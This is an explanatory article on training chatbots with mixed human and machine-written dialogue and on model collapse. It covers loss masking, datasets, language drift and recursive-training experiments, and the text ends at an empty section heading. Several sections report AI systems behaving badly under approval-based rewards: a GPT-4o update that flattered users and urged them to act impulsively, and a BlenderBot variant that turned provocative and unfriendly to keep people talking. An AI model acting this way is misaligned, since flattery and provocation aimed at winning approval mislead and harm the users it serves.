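# Training chatbots on a mix of human and machine-written dialogue, and the risk of model collapse

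## What partially synthetic dialogue data is and what can go wrong with it

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word in a text. Its developers first train it on a huge body of general writing, then on example conversations so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Training the model to reproduce example replies is called supervised fine-tuning.

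Partially synthetic dialogue data consists of conversations in which people wrote some turns and a language model wrote the others. In many datasets, people wrote the user's messages and the model wrote the replies. Such data is cheap to produce and often yields good chatbots. But a chatbot trained on it can pick up the habits and gaps of the model that wrote the replies, and if the chatbot's own replies are then used to train a successor, small losses can add up. Researchers call the severe form "model collapse". Most experiments on collapse used plain text or images, so it is partly a guess how far their results hold for dialogue.

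### A training example and its loss mask

The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a fine-tuning program, gives a minimal chat example. The user turn is "What color is the sky?" and the reply is "It is blue." The software joins the two into one string, adds markers that show who is speaking, and splits the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and large when the probability is near 0. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss.

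A loss mask restricts this to the reply. The software gives every token of the user turn the label -100, a code for "ignore", and averages the loss over what is left. For a user turn P and a reply of n tokens r₁ to rₙ, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(r_j \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "It", "is", "blue" and the full stop probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The average loss is about 0.35. The model reads the question about the sky before it answers, so the question affects these probabilities, but training doesn't teach it to write such questions.

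A dataset can contain a large share of human text and still supply no human training targets. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) released a million real conversations with ChatGPT, in which users wrote about 40% of the tokens. If training masks the loss on user turns, the model learns to imitate only ChatGPT's replies. The users' messages still determine which questions come up, and in what languages and tone.

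*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking, which is that computing loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Hugging Face applies the mask by default to data already split into prompt and completion, but the engineer has to switch it on for conversational data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model whose ordinary version was trained on every reply in a conversation, while the version that reasons before answering was trained only on the last reply.

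It is also not clear that masking prompts completely is the best choice. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned 525 models, giving prompt and reply tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. The standard setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for replies, never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best of 35 settings was chosen on the same benchmarks used for the comparison. But giving user tokens any weight makes it directly important whether a human or a machine wrote them.

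### Who writes the turns, and why curators mix them

People or machines can write either side of a conversation, which gives four combinations.

OpenAssistant is the standard example of human questions with human replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, who took turns playing user and assistant. *ReSURE* (2025), a paper on unreliable dialogue data, lists the set as "Human only", which is nearly right, though Kilcher and colleagues count 8,576 synthetic messages in it and acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools. WildChat pairs human user turns with machine replies, the most common form of partially synthetic data.

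No person takes part in UltraChat's dialogues. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one playing the user, and obtained about 1.5 million dialogues. When the simulated user was given only the conversation so far, it tended to take on the assistant's role, so the researchers added prompts that gave it a personality.

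Dialogue data that pairs machine-written questions with human-written replies is unusual. To build WikiDialog, Dai, Chaganty and colleagues (*Dialog Inpainting*, 2022) treated the sentences of a Wikipedia passage as one speaker's turns in a conversation and trained a model to fill in the other speaker's questions. The replies are human only in a loose sense, since nobody wrote them as answers. The team used the dataset to train search systems, not chatbots.

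A single conversation can also mix human and machine-written messages. *TurnWise* (2026) takes a real opening message from WildChat, has GPT-4.1 write related user turns, and places them before it, so the human message comes last in a conversation that never took place. This is meant to supply long conversations, which the source data mostly lacked.

Coverage is one reason to mix human and synthetic dialogue. Real users ask things no curator would think of, but they leave gaps, and a product that has not launched has no users to learn from. Another reason is price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human example at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at about a cent. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of two candidate replies and a judgement of which is better. Nearly all the money spent on synthetic examples went on the judging. Writing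 the conversations, about 105,000 after filtering, cost less than $16.

In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Human data overtook it on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of three models. It never caught up on summarisation. At $13,000, nearly every mixture of the two did worse than the better source alone, which is some evidence against mixing for its own sake. The results don't settle whether people or chatbots should write the replies, because the "human" data in this study need not contain human replies. HelpSteer3, the best of the human sets for helpfulness, consists of chatbot replies that human annotators compared.

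Machine replies also appeal to curators because they resemble one another, which makes them easier to learn from. This reason bears more closely on collapse. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on coding questions from Stack Exchange with either the human answers or answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A measure of vocabulary richness varied three times as much across the human answers (a standard deviation of 24.2 against 8.1), but a grading model rated the two sets about equally helpful. The model trained on machine answers solved 31.0% of test problems at the first attempt, against 26.6% for the model trained on human answers. The tests ran the code, so a judge's preference for machine prose cannot explain the gap. Uniformity did not make up for poor quality, though. Replies from the weaker Llama-2-13B-chat were about as uniform but got much lower grades, and the model trained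 on them solved 26.4%.

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that training the model Mistral-7B on human answers it had rewritten in its own style worked better than training it on the originals, on every dataset but one. Reduced variety can therefore be an advantage in a single round of training.

### One round or a loop

Training a model once on another model's replies is called distillation. It can pass on a style, a factual error or a narrow vocabulary, but the damage can't compound in a single round. It can compound in a loop, where each model trains on data the previous model generated. Each round of the loop is called a generation. A company could create such a loop unintentionally by fine-tuning each new chatbot on logs of conversations with the old one.

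Yarin Gal, an Oxford researcher who has studied such loops, told Communications of the ACM that collapse needs multiple steps, each dependent on the output of the one before. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data of generation t as a blend,

$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_t$$

where D₀ is the distribution of human data, pₜ is the distribution of what the current model writes, and λₜ is the machine share. With λₜ = 1 in every round the loop is purely synthetic.

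Distributional drift is the growing difference between how often things occur in human text and how often they occur in the training data or output. It tends to appear first in the tail, which contains the rare words, topics and styles. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually has far less variance. Researchers still disagree about how much loss counts as collapse.

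Shumailov and colleagues trace the process to three kinds of error. The first comes from finite samples, because any limited set of replies leaves some things out by chance. The second comes from limited capacity, because a model may be unable to represent the data however much of it there is. Their example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The third comes from imperfect training, where the procedure fails to find the best model the architecture allows. These errors can occasionally offset one another, but more often they build up.

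If a model copied the frequencies in its data exactly and wrote by plain random sampling, sampling error would be about as likely to make a phrase used in 60% of replies rarer in the next generation as more common. Self-reinforcement, in which a habit or error spreads because the model's output returns as training data, needs a systematic bias, which the settings used to generate text can supply. Operators often run a model at low "temperature", which favours words that are already likely. Suppose two possible opening words have probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the more likely word appears in 69% of replies. If each new model learns the new proportions exactly and writes at the same temperature, that share rises to 84% in the second round and 96% in the third, almost eliminating the other word.

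### How a rare reply disappears

Chance alone can still permanently remove rare kinds of reply. Suppose that one human reply in 1,000 is a poem, and that a curator draws 1,000 replies. The probability that the sample contains no poems is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If a model learns exactly the frequencies in that sample, and its output is the only data for the next model, no later model will produce poems. If the sample contains one poem, the risk of losing poems in the next round is again nearly 37%. The probability that they have disappeared permanently rises to about 53% after two samples and 84% after ten.

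Shumailov and colleagues show that if this idealised loop repeats indefinitely with samples of fixed size, one type of reply eventually takes over completely. Each type's chance of taking over equals its original frequency. Real loops, however, run for a few rounds, and real models do not simply copy frequencies. A type of reply missing from the fine-tuning data can still appear, since a chatbot that read poems in pre-training may still write one after fine-tuning on data without any.

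If each generation adds 100 fresh human replies, each batch has a 9.5% chance of containing the poem. Over ten generations, or 1,000 new replies, the chance that it appears at least once is about 63%. After thirty generations it is 95%. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) give an exact law for loops with a fixed quota of fresh data, which they tested on two-dimensional points and small images. In the law's simplest form, the number of rare items in the next training set is the sum of two independent random counts, one from the human quota at the human rate and one from the machine quota at the current model's rate. Once the machine rate has fallen to zero, rare items can return only through the human quota.

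If a curator instead adds the same 100 human replies in every generation, the sample is drawn only once. There is a 90.5% chance that those replies don't include the poem, in which case reusing them never brings it back. If they do include it, they put it back in every generation, which protects it better than fresh batches do. Xie and Hu's blend formula doesn't capture this difference because D₀ stands for the whole human distribution, while a curator has only a sample of it. Work on image generators also suggests that fresh data matters. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) credits Alemohammad and colleagues with showing in 2023 that such training loops lose quality or variety when too little fresh real data enters each generation.

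### Measuring variety

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the reply about the sky, with its loss of 0.35, has a perplexity of about 1.4. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some measure a new model's perplexity on human text, where a rise means that the model has become worse at predicting what people write. Others use an older model to measure the perplexity of the new model's output, which falls as that output becomes more predictable.

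Counting different word sequences is a cruder way to measure diversity and needs no model. The replies "It is blue" and "It is red" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, which gives a share of 0.75. Longer texts contain more repetition, so the comparison is fair only between samples of equal size. The result also depends on whether one counts within each reply or across all of them. Ding and colleagues report that UltraChat has the highest lexical diversity of eight datasets, but they scored each message separately and averaged the scores. This method doesn't detect repetition between messages, so a thousand copies of one message with varied wording would score very high.

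Text embeddings can detect when replies have similar meanings, even if their wording differs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. If the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of replies shrinks, the replies have become more similar in content.

All of these are averages, which are poor at showing when a model gets worse at rare kinds of reply. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a poem, and the model becomes so much worse at predicting poems that its loss on them rises by 5 per token. If poems are about as long as other replies, overall perplexity rises by only half a percent. Counting the outputs in each category can also mislead. After six rounds of an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical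 bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level.

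## Chatbots that learned from their own conversations

Every conversation with a chatbot is possible training data, and researchers were training chatbots on such conversations years before ChatGPT. Their systems were small and weak by today's standards, but they offer evidence from actual dialogue, including one direct test of what happens when researchers add a bot's own replies to its training set.

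### Negotiating agents that drifted from English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook built a program that bargains in English (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Two players see the same few books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for them. They must agree by chat on who gets what, or both score zero. The team collected 5,808 negotiations between crowdworkers and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily.

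To make the agent bargain harder, the researchers had it practise against a copy of itself. After each conversation, training made the words it had used more likely if its score was above the running average and less likely if it was below. The score didn't depend on grammar, and when both copies learned at once, a message only had to work on the other changing copy. The copies moved away from human language, and slides from a talk by Lewis and colleagues show messages like "balls have zero to me to me to me".

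To limit drift, the team froze one copy, so that the learner always faced a partner that had only imitated people. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four practice updates. The messages stayed readable, but some drift remained. Perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which Lewis and colleagues caution may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language.

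Scores from practising against a machine were also misleading. The agent's average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against the frozen copy, but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, largely because more conversations ended without a deal. Agents trained to maximise their score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the copy than on humans.

Researchers came to call this problem language drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy that needs no further human data after the start. A "student" agent first learns from human text. In each round, the researchers copy the student to make a "teacher", train the teacher on the task, and have it write examples. The student then imitates these for a limited number of steps, which is meant to pass on the regular parts of the teacher's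 language but not its quirks. They tested this on translation, with one agent translating French into English and another translating that English into German. Only the German counted towards the score. With ordinary training, the German improved by 11.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the English lost 10.2. With the new method, the German gained 12.6 points and the English held steady. Mixing in human data, as Lewis's team had done, could also protect the English, but the settings that did so gave German scores 0.9 to 3.6 points lower. When the researchers stopped the student-teacher rounds and went on with ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate.

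### The self-feeding chatbot

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that made small talk with crowdworkers and took new training examples from those chats. The initial training data came from PersonaChat, a collection of get-to-know-you conversations between pairs of strangers, which supplies about 131,000 human training examples. The bot that gathered the new data had learned from only 20,000 of them.

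After each user turn, a classifier estimates how satisfied the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It relies heavily on the user's latest message, since people who get a nonsensical reply tend to write things like "what are you talking about". The next step depends on the score:

- Above 0.5, the software saves the user's message as a new target, with the conversation up to that point as its context. The bot will learn to say what the user said.
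- Below 0.5, the bot apologises and asks, "What should I have said instead?" The software saves the answer as a feedback example, and the bot asks for a new topic.

From time to time the researchers retrain the bot on the original human dialogues and everything it has collected.

The bot can imitate its users because both speakers in small talk say the same kinds of things. Either one might mention a new puppy, for example. An assistant that imitated its users would learn to ask for help with homework rather than give it. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect the feedback half of the method to carry over better.

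In a sample of 200 pieces of feedback, 53% could serve as replies word for word. The rest were suggestions ("you could say..."), instructions, such as telling the bot to answer the question about having children, or lists of options. The researchers left the feedback unedited and trained the same network that chose replies to predict feedback as a separate task, marked with a special token.

This bot chose its replies from 127,712 sentences in the human dialogues instead of writing its own. It ranked the sentences and sent the one with the highest score. In the main test, the model saw a conversation between two people and had to pick the real next message from 20 candidates, of which 19 were random. Random guessing would score 5%.

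| Added to the human dialogues | Accuracy with 20,000 human examples (%) | Accuracy with 131,000 human examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 user messages from bot chats | 35.4 | 45.0 |
| 60,000 feedback examples | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 46.3 |
| 33,000 bot replies, unfiltered | 19.3 | 39.0 |
| 32,000 bot replies with estimated satisfaction above 0.5 | 22.7 | 40.4 |

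Recycled conversations helped more when the starting set was small. With 20,000 PersonaChat examples, adding both kinds of human text raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%, slightly more than the 39.1% the team got by using 60,000 PersonaChat examples alone. The 120,000 messages from the bot's own chats therefore helped about as much as 40,000 extra examples of people talking to each other. When the team started with the full 131,000 examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points.

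On average, 20,000 pieces of feedback improved the bot about as much as 60,000 ordinary user messages, probably because each piece responded to an apparent mistake. When the researchers retrained the bot halfway through collecting 40,000 feedback examples, the final model scored 0.4 points higher than one whose feedback was all collected with the older bot. Retraining midway through collecting user messages showed no such benefit.

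### Why the bot's own replies did harm

The last two rows of the table are the closest thing in this early work to a test of self-reinforcement. With 20,000 human examples, bot replies made up about 62% of the training set, and adding them as targets cut accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. With 131,000 human examples, bot replies made up about 20%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points instead of 11, so the extra human data only about halved the drop.

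In one of the published conversations, a user asks whether the bot would prefer the beach or the woods for a picnic, and it answers, "good, going to the doctor soon, i've some issue with my knees". If that exchange goes into the training set, the next model learns to treat an irrelevant reply as a good answer.

The sentence about knees is good English, and a person wrote it, as with every line the bot sent. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from putting human sentences in the wrong places, not from bland or repetitive machine prose. The experiment is good evidence that errors can reinforce themselves, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot that composes its own text loses variety. It also covers only one round of retraining. A bot trained on 20,000 human examples had picked all the replies, so in the experiment with 131,000 examples, a better model was in effect imitating a worse one. Li,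 Hua and colleagues got the opposite result on coding questions, where GPT-3.5's answers made better training targets than human ones, so the quality of the bot matters a great deal.

Filtering by satisfaction recovered less than a third of the loss. The classifier was good at spotting bad replies: even with only 1,000 training examples, 84% of the turns it flagged were real mistakes, and it caught 84% of all mistakes. But choosing training targets requires finding good replies, so the researchers built a second classifier to separate replies that users had rated 5 out of 5 from those rated 3 or below. Even with more than 34,000 training examples, at least 30% of its picks were wrong at any useful setting. Hancock and colleagues explain that complaints sound alike, whereas a conversation that is going well looks like any normal conversation. The chatbot itself lacks the skill of recognising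 a good reply, so a filter built from the same data has trouble supplying it.

### Reading approval from users' behaviour

Users tire of being asked "What should I have said instead?", and most people never rate anything. Jason Weston, who co-wrote the self-feeding paper, later joined a team that tried to do without explicit feedback. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million bot messages from the public deployment of Meta's BlenderBot, along with the human messages around them. The team labelled a bot message as good if the user's response met a simple condition. In different versions, the user had toReply at all, write at least 20 words, or send a joyful-sounding reply of at least five words.

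For each condition, the team trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier chose among them. The team never trained BlenderBot on its old messages, which avoided the problem in Hancock's experiment. Bad replies in the logs became negative examples for the classifier.

Crowdworkers preferred replies chosen to draw long answers over the ordinary bot's by 12 percentage points (43% to 31%, with the rest ties). For replies chosen to draw joyful answers, the margin was 9.5 points. Choosing replies just to keep the user talking brought no improvement and made the bot more provocative, since people do respond to provocation. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Selecting for joy halved the controversial share from 17% to 8.5%, though Pang and colleagues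 note that such a bot may also avoid serious subjects. Most of the signals also made the bot ask more questions. The team suggested that redeploying the improved bot and collecting new reactions might correct these problems, but didn't try it.

### Corrections as training data

Users of modern assistants often explain what was wrong with a response. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that Weston also co-wrote, used GPT-4o to classify the user turns in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. In another 26.5%, the user tried again with some guidance, such as asking for more creative ideas or pointing out that an essay was too short. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so a system that learned only from such turns would have little data.

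Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Where a user had followed up with guidance, they asked Llama to revise its reply accordingly. The original and the revision became a preference pair, and training made the revision more likely relative to the original. Hancock's system trained on the user's own words, whereas both replies in these pairs are machine-written and the user contributes the direction of the change. Because the users were reacting to ChatGPT's replies, their complaints may not fit Llama's.

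A judging model compared the results with ChatGPT's original replies. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after, but most of that gain didn't depend on the corrections. When Llama wrote its second attempt from scratch, without seeing the user's follow-up, the trained model still won 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, the two versions scored nearly the same, 35.2% with the corrections and 34.7% without. The corrections seem to help mainly with matching what particular users want.

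They also need heavy filtering. The method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test when a separate scoring model removed poor pairs, but only 2.5 without it. Some of the noise comes from users. *WildReward* (2026), which also looks for feedback in WildChat, describes people complaining when a model had correctly refused a request. A system that treated every complaint as valid would learn to stop refusing.

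Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use follow-ups without generating any new replies. They take a logged reply and compute the model's probability for each of its tokens twice, once normally and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For a conversation x, a follow-up o and a reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, each token gets the score

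$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In one example, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the model gave the first unnecessary word a probability of 0.6 without the complaint in its context and 0.06 with it. The score is then about -2.3, so training makes that word less likely.

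Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations with this method raised the AlpacaEval score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions, and two versions of another open model, Olmo3, gained about one point each. These improvements are modest, but they came from raw conversations, with no human labels and no separate scoring model. The method depends on the model understanding the user's complaint, because the only training signal is the model's own reassessment of its answer.

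In both studies, the models learned from old logs of conversations with ChatGPT. Neither team released the improved model to users and trained it again on the resulting conversations, although Jin and colleagues expect major gains from doing so.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI regularly updates a model that people are using, and an update in April 2025 went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April. This version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

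ChatGPT's training ends with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. Its assessment was early and gives no figure for any single cause.

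Users gave the model's agreeable replies high ratings, which served as a reward, and the next version wrote more replies like them. This self-reinforcement wasn't model collapse, as nobody has suggested that the model was imitating its old replies.

OpenAI's checks had little chance of catching this. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term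 satisfaction.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate goodbyes. Giving this signal a lot of weight made the model overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. With a moderate weight, the share still reached 2.0%, but the bot didn't repeat itself in the same way. The paper recommends trying several weights and picking one that doesn't cause this overuse.

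### Learning every night

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) let the training loop continue. Small language models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The study covers 127 such runs, some lasting a simulated year. The tasks were online shopping and customer service, with programs playing the users, so the evidence is more about agents doing tasks than about conversation. But the design is close to the one that failed for Hancock, since in both the model trains on its own filtered output.

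Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that was given only the user's request and reaction. One version counted polite resignation as success, as when a shopper thanks the assistant for trying and says they'll look elsewhere. Three of its five runs collapsed after a first night of training on such failures. In the customer service tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the job had been done. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

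Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the larger the share of failures among the accepted attempts, the worse the model tended to end up (a rank correlation of -0.81, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship). For two weeks, an improved judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes. They then slowly declined, and by day 60 they were doing no better than models that judged themselves. Almost none of the accepted attempts were failures by then, but few attempts were being accepted.

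## Training each model on the last one's text

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on model collapse. Each model trained on everything its predecessor had written, whereas Kongsilp's agents trained only on attempts that a judge had accepted. The experiment used Wikipedia text instead of dialogue. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

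### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

The team used OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loop worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune OPT-125m on the human articles. This lowered its perplexity on other human articles from 115 to 34. The result is model 0.
2. Cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and have model 0 write the next 64 tokens after each block. The continuations form a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
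3. Fine-tune a model on the synthetic dataset to get model 1.
4. Have model 1 continue the human blocks, train model 2 on the results, and carry on up to model 9.

The prompts were human text in every generation, as in chat data where people write the questions and a model writes the answers. Unlike in such data, the same prompts were reused each time. The training text was entirely synthetic from model 1 onwards. Researchers call this regime "replace", and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues that it is less realistic than letting data accumulate.

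Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop five times with different random seeds. They report a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since model 0 had a perplexity of 34, this must be the increase, which implies a perplexity of 54 to 62. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the published chart as showing perplexity rising early, then falling to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above model 0, or about 38 to 51. The increase of 20 to 28 points may therefore describe the peak. Either way, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before any fine-tuning.

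In a second version, each new training set also included a random tenth of the human text. Perplexity then rose only slightly on a chart whose scale runs from 32 to 42. But these models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human text. The team drew a new tenth each time, so if the draws were independent, about 61% of the human text would have reappeared at least once over nine generations.

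### From church towers to jackrabbits

One prompt comes from an article about medieval English church towers. Model 0 produced a muddled but relevant passage on Perpendicular Revival architecture. Model 1's continuation mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Model 5 produced a long list of languages, ending with Kazakh and Kyrgyz. Model 9's output described architecture as home to large populations of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits, and cut off after the word "yellow".

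Later models often repeated themselves. To test whether repetition was causing the decline, the team penalised repeated words during generation. This made the models produce less likely continuations, and the models trained on those did even worse, with twice the perplexity of the original.

The team also used model 0 to score how likely its successors' text was. Over the generations, more passages scored as very likely, but the least likely ones became stranger, including some that model 0 would practically never have written. The output became more predictable overall while picking up new errors.

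Beam search probably contributed to this. The team used it to generate text, tracking the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returning the most probable one at the end. Like a low temperature, beam search favours text that is already common, so each new training set was more predictable than the model that generated it.

### Early and late collapse

Collapse starts in the tail of the distribution (early collapse) and can continue until little variety is left (late collapse). Shumailov and colleagues saw late collapse most clearly in much simpler models. One model described two clusters of points, and each generation trained on a thousand new points. By generation 50 the model had the shape of the clusters wrong, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a single point. An image model that began with handwritten digits was drawing something like a mixture of all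 of them by generation 20.

The language model didn't get that far, and the 2023 preprint reports "only early signs" of collapse in fine-tuned language models. Whether the result counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. It doesn't count if errors must grow without limit, because perplexity levelled off, but it does count if a model has collapsed once it starts producing material with no basis in the original data.

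### Why a bell curve gets narrower

A one-dimensional bell curve, or Gaussian, shows how repeated sampling can cause collapse without any help from a weak model or a biased generation method. The curve has a mean μ, which gives its centre, and a variance σ², which gives its spread. Draw M numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new curve. Then draw M numbers from the new curve and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, describe each step in a form equivalent to

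$$\mu_{k+1} = \mu_k + \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{M}}\,Z_k, \qquad \sigma^2_{k+1} = \sigma^2_k\,\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}$$

Here Zₖ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and χ² with M−1 degrees of freedom is the sum of M−1 squared numbers of that kind. That sum averages M−1, so the factor that multiplies the variance averages exactly 1, but this doesn't guarantee that the variance holds steady.

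The variance shrinks in nearly every run even though its average across runs stays the same, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. Suppose the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half in each round. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. Over many rounds, the variance falls towards zero in nearly every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average unchanged.

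For the bell curve, the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(M−1), so the variance in a typical run is roughly

$$\sigma^2_k \approx \sigma^2_0\,e^{-k/(M-1)}$$

The typical variance falls to a tenth of its starting value after about 20 rounds with ten numbers per round, and after about 230 rounds with 100 numbers per round.

Meanwhile, the mean shifts randomly, in large steps while the curve is wide and smaller ones as it narrows, so it eventually settles, usually away from the original mean. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the current curve and the original grows without limit even as the variance goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growing distance comes from the shifting mean and is not itself evidence that the tails have vanished.

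When the samples are large, sampling alone causes collapse only slowly. For a model that only copies word frequencies, Suresh and colleagues show that a word occurring c times in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−c/k). A word that occurs ten times thus has at least a 67% chance of surviving nine generations, and one that occurs 50 times has a chance of over 99%. Sampling can remove rare words that quickly, but it is unlikely to have turned text about church architecture into text about jackrabbits. The errors of a very small model and the use of beam search probably contributed more to that change.

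### Three loops in image models

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues compared three kinds of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, first released in 2023). They used image generators, mostly trained on photographs of faces or handwritten digits, and trained each new model from scratch. They measured how realistic the generated images were (quality) and how much of the range of real images they covered (variety).

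- In the fully synthetic loop, each model trained only on earlier models' images. Both quality and variety fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew more visible with each generation, and by generation 10 the digits were illegible.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, the original real images stayed in every training set. The same decline occurred more slowly. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that fixed real data only delays it, though others have read their chart as showing that the decline levels off.
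- In the fresh data loop, each generation also received new real images. With enough of them, quality and variety settled at a stable level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. A modest amount of synthetic data could even help, while too much did harm.

The team also varied how strongly the generator favoured typical images. A stronger preference is like lowering a chatbot's temperature or publishing only its best answers. In the fully synthetic loop, it preserved quality but made variety fall faster. The digits stayed legible, but the images of each digit became nearly identical, which a person checking them one at a time would not have noticed.

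Alemohammad and colleagues criticise the Wikipedia experiment for leaving out this trade-off. The criticism is only partly fair, because Shumailov's team used beam search, which also favours typical output, but they didn't vary how strongly it did so to measure the effect.

### Falling variety in summaries, abstracts and stories

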